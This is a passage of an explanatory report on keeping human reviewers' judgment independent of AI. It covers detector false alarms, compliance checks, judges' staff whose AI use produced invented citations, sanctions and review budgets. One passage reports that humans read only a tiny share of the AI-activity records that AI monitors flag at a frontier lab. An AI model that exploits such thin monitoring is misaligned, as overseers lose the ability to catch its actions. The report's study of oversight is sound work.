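The detector is equally good in all three rows, but when only 1% of reviewers break the rule, more than half of the people it flags are innocent. A flag is weaker evidence when more people comply, so institutions whose rules work well have the most reason to distrust the detector.

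The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over many writers. Rao and colleagues point out that someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's will be flagged repeatedly. If the detector flags all five of that person's reviews, the result looks like overwhelming evidence of AI use, but all five flags are false alarms caused by the same writing style. Writing styles also change as people read more AI text, so a false-alarm rate measured on old reviews may be too low for new ones.

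Detectors can also struggle to tell a text that an AI wrote from one that a person wrote and an AI polished. Agarwal and colleagues noted before the conference that allowing polishing under Policy B would rule out some detection tools. The courts of Quebec make a similar distinction. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) explains that, after a judge's decision turned out to cite invented cases, the courts adopted guidelines that let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse evidence or draft reasons. A detector that flagged a Quebec judgment couldn't show whether the judge had used AI in a permitted or a prohibited way.

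Conferences have used AI detectors with varying caution. In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used them only to decide which papers and reviews people should look at more closely. Because of the risk of false alarms, it would act against a paper only if a senior referee found concrete evidence, such as invented references. NeurIPS went further with authors in its position paper track. It used a detector from the company Pangram and announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) and request evidence of substantial human involvement for another 123.

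The table makes the NeurIPS decision look less reckless. The track received about 970 submissions, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce at most ten false flags among the 301 papers. But a rejected author can't tell whether their paper is one of the ten. Asking for drafts or notes before deciding, as NeurIPS did with the 123, gives innocent people a chance to clear themselves. AI use seems common in peer review too. Semafor reports that one AI conference in 2025 judged 21% of its reviews likely to be AI-generated.

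Detectors are better suited to estimating how common AI use is than to accusing individuals. If an institution knows the detector's error rates, it can correct the share of texts flagged:

share written with AI = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the bottom row of the table, the detector flags 189 of 10,000 reviews, or 1.89%. The formula correctly gives (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 1%, even though the detector can't identify which reviews make up that 1%.

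### A reviewer who consults AI and then writes alone

A more basic limitation of hidden marks and detectors is that they examine the text, not the judgment behind it, which an abstention rule is supposed to protect. This limitation matters more for oversight than for academic publishing.

Suppose the official in the depot case asks a model whether the site is safe, reads its answer, closes the window and writes the assessment alone. No examination of the text will reveal the AI use, because the official wrote every word. Yet the model's estimate has anchored the official's, which the rule was meant to prevent. The same examination may flag a colleague who works out the flood risk from the river records and then asks an AI to improve the grammar, even though the colleague's judgment was unassisted.

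Text-based checks can therefore miss the more harmful violation while catching the less harmful one. An institution that detects no AI text still knows little about whether its reviewers think for themselves. To learn more, it has to control the conditions in which they work or test their judgment directly.

### Rooms, logs, drafts, questions and declarations

| Method | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
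|---|---|---|
| Supervised room without devices | Whether anyone used AI during the session | What reviewers read or heard before they came in |
| Logs on official computers | Which AI tools someone opened, when, and on which case | Use of a private phone or a home computer |
| Drafts with timestamps | Whether a text grew over hours or arrived in one piece | Where the ideas came from |
| Oral questioning on the reasons | Whether the reviewer understands and can defend the decision | Whether the reviewer reached it alone |
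| Signed declaration | What honest people did | What dishonest people did |

A supervised room is the only method in the table that prevents the official in the depot case from consulting a model and then writing alone, and it does so only if the official first opens the file in the room. Providing and supervising a room is expensive, so this method suits a short panel meeting or a drill better than three weeks of work on a licence. The supervisor needs to see the devices but not the documents, so the deliberation stays confidential. People who need assistive technology should get a prepared laptop.

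Logs cost much less, but they depend on people using official equipment. New York's state courts let staff use only approved AI tools, on court devices and after a training course, according to Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). This at least makes useful logs possible. Quebec's judges have no approved tool, Lee notes, so a judge there who uses AI has to use a commercial product, and the supplier will probably own any record of that use.

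A complete ban can create the same blind spot by pushing staff to use AI on private devices. An institution that allows AI on official computers for some tasks and bans it for others will probably see more of how its staff use it.

Timestamps are easy to misread. Text that appears all at once may come from a reviewer's own handwritten notes, and text that grew slowly may still follow a model's reasoning. Timestamps are most useful for confirming an honest person's account after someone has raised a doubt. In a judgment-first procedure, they can also expose perfunctory entries, which tend to arrive within seconds.

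Oral questioning tests whether an official understands the decision, which an institution should care about anyway. A colleague might ask which gauge readings mattered most, what the strongest argument against the decision was, and what evidence would have changed it. Someone who copied an AI's assessment without thinking will struggle to answer, but someone who studied it carefully may answer very well. An honest reviewer may also do badly because of nerves or because the decision was two months ago. A poor answer is therefore a good reason to have someone else redo the assessment, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer used AI.

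Declarations are useful, even though they look like the weakest check. A rule like ICLR's, which requires people to disclose any use of an LLM, reminds honest people of a duty they might forget. It also makes a later breach easier to deal with, because nobody can claim not to have known the rule. The declaration should ask specific questions, such as "Did you see any AI output about this case before you recorded your judgment?", because a reviewer who read an AI summary in the file could truthfully sign a statement that they "did not use AI".

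### Testing whether judgments depend on AI

Regulators face a similar choice when they check human oversight under the EU's AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether overseers detect errors. Checklists require few resources, but an institution can complete every item without having effective oversight. Tests provide real evidence, but they need time and expertise, and the results may not apply in other settings.

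A test could also detect hidden reliance on AI. The agency prepares two sets of planted cases. In set A, the popular AI models get the answer wrong and a careful person can get it right. In set B, the models are right and people often go wrong. Reviewers judge a random half of each set in a supervised room and the other half at their desks. They are supposed to work without AI in both places.

| | Right answers in the room | Right answers at their desks |
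|---|---|---|
| Set A: AI is wrong | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Set B: AI is right, people struggle | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

In this invented example, reviewers at their desks do worse on cases that mislead AI and better on cases that are easy for AI. Tiredness or interruptions would lower scores on both kinds of case. Secret use of AI would explain both differences, even if reviewers wrote every word themselves.

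The approach extends the logic of testing two AI tools for shared errors, and it is a proposal, not an established method. It needs results from many reviewers, because a few cases can't show that a particular person cheated. An agency can use it to learn that its rule isn't working, and managers can then look for the reason. Reviewers may be using AI because they have too many cases, and more checks won't solve that problem.

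### Two federal judges whose staff used AI

Checks are harder to arrange for people without an ordinary manager, such as judges and ministers. In a Northwestern University survey reported by the Queens Daily Eagle, more than 60% of the US federal judges who responded had already used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% used one weekly or daily.

In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order listed 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case and quoted four phrases that the law doesn't contain. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that it also cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the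 federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and that an early draft had gone onto the court's docket without the usual review.

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had a similar problem with an opinion issued in June 2025. A law-school intern had used ChatGPT without permission and without telling anyone, and nobody in the chambers noticed before the opinion went out. Neals's chambers and the intern's law school both already prohibited generative AI in legal research and drafting, according to the judge's letter as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

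Litigants found the errors in both cases, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, worried that a party too poor to hire a good lawyer might never have exposed them. In a speech the committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he also criticised both judges for removing the orders from the public record without explanation.

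When an appeals court reviewed the Mississippi case in October 2026, it could read Wingate's missing original order only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Wingate had said that leaving a flawed order on the record would confuse people. A court can prevent that confusion by marking the order as withdrawn instead of removing it, and anyone who checks compliance needs the withdrawn version.

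Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently and attach printed copies of the cases it cites. Judge Neals put the ban in writing and added several levels of review, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Printing the cases should catch invented ones, but no citation check will reveal whether a model proposed the outcome.

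These incidents came to light because the AI made absurd mistakes. As models improve, fewer orders will contain invented plaintiffs, and outsiders will be less likely to notice that a model did the reasoning.

### A lawsuit over a ruling allegedly made by AI

In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant in Nevada sued a state judge in federal court, alleging that the judge had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. US judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously, but the plaintiff argued that a ruling made without any human thought isn't a judicial act.

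Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case in August 2026, as described in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order* (2026). Immunity applied because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute concerned a case pending before the defendant judge. Immunity depends on the type of act, not on how the judge carried it out, so the court didn't examine whether the allegation was true.

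There are good reasons for this result. Anyone who loses a case could allege that the judge used AI, and judges who had to defend themselves against every such claim might start to favour the litigants most likely to sue. But the ruling also removes a way for an outsider to obtain evidence that might have shown how a judge reached a decision. The law professor Eugene Volokh notes in the article that the plaintiff can still appeal or complain to the state's disciplinary body.

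### Who can inspect a judge's or a minister's work

Having an appeals court do the checking threatens judicial independence least, because appeals courts already review other judges' decisions. But an appeals court normally sees only the order and the case record. In the Mississippi case, the appeals court relied on Wingate's own explanation of how the errors arose.

A disciplinary commission can investigate further. A bill that State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in New York in November 2026 would make it misconduct for a judge to issue an order containing invented legal authority. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how much the judge was to blame, whether the inventions affected the outcome, and whether to impose a sanction. The commission is independent of the judge's court and can already admonish judges publicly or remove them. The bill doesn't forbid AI, so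 a judge who let a model decide a case would not violate it if the citations were real.

Legislators are a riskier choice. Grassley's letters brought out more public information about the two cases than the courts had volunteered. But Wingate had blocked a politically contested law, and if senators regularly questioned judges about how they wrote such rulings, judges might reasonably see it as pressure over the outcome. Grassley also warned that Congress would step in if the judiciary didn't fix the problem. A legislature can safely ask whether courts have rules and enforce them, but it should leave individual cases to someone else.

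In July 2025, the federal courts' administration issued interim guidance that cautions against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users consider whether to disclose their use of it, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The letter mentions no procedure for checking whether anyone follows the guidance.

A workable inspection would separate the fact of AI use from the content of deliberations:

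1. The court's IT staff keep a log of which AI tools each chambers opened and when, without the text of any query.
2. An inspector from outside the court, such as a retired judge, draws closed cases at random. Random selection keeps anyone from targeting a judge over an unpopular ruling, and closed cases can no longer be influenced.
3. The inspector compares the log with the chambers' declarations. If they conflict, the inspector may question the judge and staff in confidence and read the drafts.
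4. The inspector reports only whether the chambers obeyed the rule, and may not comment on whether the decision was right.

Like any system based on logs, the inspection would miss AI use on private devices. It would have had a fair chance of exposing an intern who used ChatGPT on a court computer, and staff who know that someone may check the logs have a reason to ask before they use an AI tool.

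Ministers need a different arrangement because they mostly rely on advice from civil servants. Like a clerk's memo to a judge, that advice may come largely from a model, so inspectors should start with the department and ask who prepared the advice and with which tools. A national auditor could plausibly do this, since auditors in many countries already read confidential government papers and report to parliament without publishing them. For the few decisions that ministers make alone, the only practical checks may be a declaration by the minister and questions from a senior official who wasn't involved.

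### Sanctions and why ICML's had force

| Sanction | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else redoes the work | Any credible doubt, whoever is to blame | ICML deleted the flagged reviews |
| Recorded warning and training | A first, careless breach that the person admits | – |
| Suspension from reviewing | Repeated breaches, or one that the person hid | ICML removed 51 referees |
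| Loss of a benefit linked to the role | A proven breach of a rule that the person had accepted | ICML rejected 497 papers |
| Dismissal or removal from office | Deliberate delegation of grave decisions, or lying to an inspector | New York's commission can remove judges |

An institution should have stronger evidence the further down the table it goes. A detector whose flags are right 48% of the time can justify a second look at the work, but not a mark on anyone's record. Having someone else redo the work is appropriate even without proof of a violation, because the people affected are entitled to a sound decision.

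ICML's sanction had force mainly because the organisers could reject the referees' own papers. A rejection can set a researcher back by months, whereas losing an unpaid refereeing job may be welcome. The referees had also agreed to the rule, and ICML had published the possible penalty beforehand. The evidence was hard to deny, and the organisers could act on it without asking an employer or a court.

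The penalty had unfair effects too. A paper usually has several authors, and most of them had presumably done nothing wrong. Of the reviewers caught, 108 lost no paper, while some others lost more than one. ICML gave a reciprocal reviewer with one flagged review the same main penalty as one with five. Other authors suffered when their papers lost reviewers midway through the process. An agency that copied this approach should penalize only the person responsible, for example by suspending their allowance for reviewing work.

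Wingate faced much milder consequences. The appeals court cancelled the injunction, citing misread precedents as well as invented facts, and gave the case to another judge, but it did not sanction him. US federal judges hold office for life and Congress can't cut their pay, so few penalties short of removal are available. Publicity is probably the most realistic penalty for people in such positions, and it requires someone outside their office to be able to establish what happened.

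Severe penalties also make people hide mistakes. A clerk who expects to be fired for admitting that an AI wrote a draft has a strong reason to stay silent until the order is public. An institution can reduce this risk by promising that anyone who reports their own breach before the decision goes out will face nothing worse than having a colleague redo the work.

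## Fitting the measures to a budget

Every measure that keeps judgment independent of AI takes up reviewers' time, and AI is also giving reviewers more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of code changes was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer doubled.

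Reviewers mostly handled the extra load by approving more changes without scrutinizing more of them. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and AI reviewers came to cover 84%. The share of changes the company had to reverse didn't rise, so the thinner review did no obvious damage. However, reversals miss many defects, and this is only one company.

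Hiring more reviewers helps less than it seems if the volume keeps compounding. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from a simple condition for real review:

V × L ≤ C

Reviewers are overloaded when the number of cases, multiplied by the time a proper review of one case takes, exceeds the time they have available. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once postpones the overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes capping the work that enters review, with long or complicated submissions counting for more. The cap suits patent offices and journals, where anyone can submit AI-written work. It matters less in a hospital, where faster AI writing doesn't increase the number of patients.

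### What delay costs

A cap on intake protects the quality of review by making people wait, but waiting also does harm. In November 2026, India's courts had more than 58 million pending cases, and some litigants had waited 15 years (Mohanty, 2026, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*). Government figures from July include more than 160,000 cases over 30 years old (Thyagarajan, *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*). Adding an hour of unassisted work to every pending case would take about 35,000 working years.

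According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2025), some Indian courts credit an AI transcription service with shortening cases by 30% to 50%. Savings that large make AI hard to refuse, but a transcription service leaves the decisions to judges. *Justice delayed before justice begins* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion article, argues that years often pass in serving notices, collecting documents and granting adjournments before a judge starts on the dispute itself. If that is right, courts can use AI to speed up procedure, and keeping it out of deliberation will have little effect on the backlog.

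### One agency's year

In this illustration, a hypothetical agency has 40 reviewers who, alongside other work, make 20,000 AI-assisted decisions a year at one hour each. The 400 most serious decisions, such as the licence for the chemicals depot, get an unassisted second review. The next 4,000 go through a judgment-first procedure. The agency also audits a random sample of closed cases by having someone decide each one again from the raw file without AI.

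| Measure | Amount | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted second review | 400 decisions at 6 hours | 2,400 |
| Judgment-first procedure | 4,000 decisions at 15 minutes | 1,000 |
| Random audit | 600 decisions at 3 hours | 1,800 |
| Skill drills | 40 reviewers for 4 days | 1,280 |
| Compliance checks | – | 200 |
| Total | | 6,680 |

The six hours for a second review consist of five and a half hours for the review itself and an average of half an hour for arbitration, assuming a quarter of cases need arbitration and each arbitration takes two hours.

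The measures add a third to the base workload and require about four full-time posts. If the agency gets no new posts, each decision in effect takes 80 minutes instead of 60. The agency then decides about 15,000 cases a year, and its backlog grows by 5,000.

The choice of AI tool also affects the cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the same reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 20,000 decisions, that would be 1,920 more reviews, so an agency should compare tools by how much review they require as well as by accuracy.

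### Where the measures overlap and depend on each other

In audits and second reviews, reviewers work through a whole case without AI, so they get the same practice as in a drill. If the 4,200 hours of this work are shared equally, each reviewer gets 105 hours, compared with 32 hours of drills. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving some decisions for people partly because this maintains their skills.

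Audit cases can't entirely replace drills, because nobody knows the right answers in advance and few of the cases contain errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who audits 15 cases a year will see a wrong one about once every three years. Drills with planted flaws are still needed to measure skill, but they don't have to provide all the practice.

The audit also makes the judgment-first records more useful. About 120 of the 600 audited cases will happen to have a locked first entry, and the agency can compare each of those entries with the audit's answer.

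Drills and other unassisted work maintain the skills that second review depends on. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from errors. In their simulation, an organisation with a weak AI checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when the checker first fails. With a strong checker, the organisation stops practising, and it catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The model shows how an organisation can neglect its reviewers' skills without being careless, because practice appears to add little while the AI works well.

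Retraining that starts after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. In Gan and Gan's arithmetic example, staff lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes effect after four periods. To stay above the required level throughout, the organisation must start about 37% above it (1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37).

Sharing second reviews among all 40 reviewers would give everyone practice, but would also send some of the most serious cases to weaker reviewers. It is probably better to share the audits among everyone and give second reviews only to people the trainer considers ready.

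### Halving the budget

Suppose the agency gets only 3,340 hours. It could divide them like this:

| Measure | Reduced amount | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted second review | 300 decisions | 1,800 |
| Judgment-first procedure | 400 decisions | 100 |
| Random audit | 200 decisions | 600 |
| Skill drills | 4 half-days | 640 |
| Compliance checks | Unchanged | 200 |
| Total | | 3,340 |

**Judgment-first procedure.** This is the first measure to cut, because it mostly changes which errors get through, not how many. In the meal experiment, forcing people to think improved their decisions when the AI was wrong but worsened them when it was right. At the rates found there, the procedure would increase total errors unless the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. The agency keeps it for 400 decisions, including the 100 that no longer get a second review. On the 3,700 decisions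 dropped from the procedure, reviewers will probably accept more of the AI's mistakes.

A half-day drill has room for three planted cases instead of six. Forty reviewers still produce 480 results a year, enough to detect a general decline, but noticing that one person's skill has faded takes twice as long. Audits and second reviews still provide an average of 60 hours of unassisted work per reviewer, but if ten experts do all the second reviews, the other 30 reviewers get at most 20 hours each from the audit.

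If an audit sample of 600 has a 2% error rate, the agency can infer that the true rate is probably between 1% and 3.5%. With a sample of 200, the range widens to between about 0.5% and 5%. The agency would need three years of these smaller samples to collect as much evidence as the full budget provides in one.

**Second review** is the last of the four to cut, because it corrects grave decisions before they take effect. In the earlier arbitration example, it removed between 20 and 41 errors per 1,000 cases, depending on how strongly the reviewers' errors correlated. Dropping it for 100 cases a year would therefore leave two to four more wrong decisions.

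Compliance checks cost little. Without them, the agency may pay for six hours of unassisted review but get the AI's opinion again, because the reviewers consulted it.

### When a review becomes a signature

The agency could instead keep all 400 second reviews and allow three hours for each. Evidence from the US patent office suggests that this would be a mistake, although it would look better in an annual report.

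Patent examiners get less time per application as they rise through the pay grades. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions. As the examiners' allotted time fell by roughly half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the objections that take longest to prepare. Inventors were less likely to obtain matching patents in Europe and Japan, which suggests that the extra US patents were weaker.

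The office usually assigns applications at random within a technical field, and the researchers allowed for examiners' years of experience, so easier cases or growing experience are unlikely to explain the result. The law probably contributes, because an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal must grant the patent, so running out of time leads to approval. An agency can reverse this for dangerous licences by ruling that no approval takes effect until the second review is complete. Underfunding then produces a queue that managers can see instead of hidden bad approvals. Detention cases would still need an interim rule, such as release on conditions.

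When review time is cut too far, the reviewer only signs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers approving AI-generated military targets after as little as twenty seconds, spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic. An agency can find the minimum time its own reviews need by timing a few competent reviewers who do the whole task without interruption. If comparing a flood estimate with the gauge readings takes at least 40 minutes, an official who approves the depot after 10 minutes can't have made the comparison.

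*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also suggests that a reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. Each of the agency's reviewers makes 500 decisions a year. If the AI is wrong in 2% of them, even a reviewer who catches only half of its errors has less than a 1% chance of finishing the year without overruling it. A year without an override is therefore a good reason to look more closely at how that reviewer works.

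Setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance is safer, because managers who wait until the queue is long will be tempted to shorten the reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that when the workload exceeds this limit, the organisation add reviewers, slow the system down or pause less important AI work.

### Who pays, and who can afford to slow down

An institution's funding can also encourage it to approve what it reviews. In *Promoting the Useful Arts*, testimony to the US Senate, Wasserman (2019) explained that examining a patent application cost the patent office about $4,200 in 2016, while a large company paid $1,600 for it. Most of the rest came from fees that applicants pay only if they get the patent. Wasserman and Frakes found that the office granted more patents when it was short of money, especially to the kinds of applicants that bring in the most fees.

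Wasserman recommended an examination fee that covers the full cost, whatever the outcome. For the invented agency, the full set of measures takes 20 minutes per decision, which costs about $20 at $60 an hour. A company that wants to open a depot can easily pay that, but people seeking asylum or benefits shouldn't have to, so the state would need to cover their fees.

Some institutions pay for review while other people suffer from the errors. An insurer, for example, pays the staff who check its AI's recommendations, but the patient bears much of the harm from a wrong refusal. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* describes a research team's concern that these staff lack the time, expertise and incentives to check properly. In Gan and Gan's model, when a moderately good checker first fails, an organisation that bears all the harm from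 its errors catches 50% of them, while one that bears 30% of the harm catches 23%. Making organisations liable for wrong decisions would narrow that gap.

Competition adds to the pressure. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, ten of them human review, and AI cuts the other 90 hours to nine. Review now takes up more than half the total time instead of a tenth, so skipping it would make the project about twice as fast. The more AI speeds up the other work, the more an organisation loses by keeping the review.

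*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that this pressure will push people out of AI development altogether (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). It reports that people at Anthropic already read only about 50 of the roughly 100,000 records of AI activity that AI monitors flag each week, after other AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Many of the flags may be false alarms, so the low share doesn't prove that serious problems get through. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of how many planted flaws its human reviewers catch.

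A company that slows down alone may lose business to rivals that don't. A regulator can remove much of that disadvantage by holding every company to the same minimum, though foreign competitors may escape the requirement. Courts don't compete for business, but governments and litigants press them to clear backlogs.

### Three figures to track

| Figure | How the agency measures it | Warning sign |
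|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Share of second reviews and audits that reach a different outcome | A sudden fall, which may mean that second reviewers are using AI or hearing the first conclusion |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Share of deliberately flawed AI drafts that reviewers stop in their daily work | A fall when the workload rises |
| Unaided scores over time | Pooled results of the skill drills | A decline from one year to the next |

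Other fields already plant errors. Pistillo and colleagues point out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the tester knows. The agency could use half of its compliance hours to plant 100 flawed drafts a year, withdrawing each one before a decision goes out. If reviewers caught 70, their true catch rate would probably be between 60% and 79%, though it may be lower because people who suspect a test tend to look harder.

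The agency also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan use a standard measure that combines the two:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of planted flaws in one year's drills and wrongly object to 5% of sound cases. The next year they catch 80% but object to 25% of sound cases. The catch rate has risen, but d′ has fallen from 2.2 to 1.5 because the reviewers have become more suspicious and worse at telling good cases from bad. With 100 flawed and 100 sound cases each year, that fall would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.
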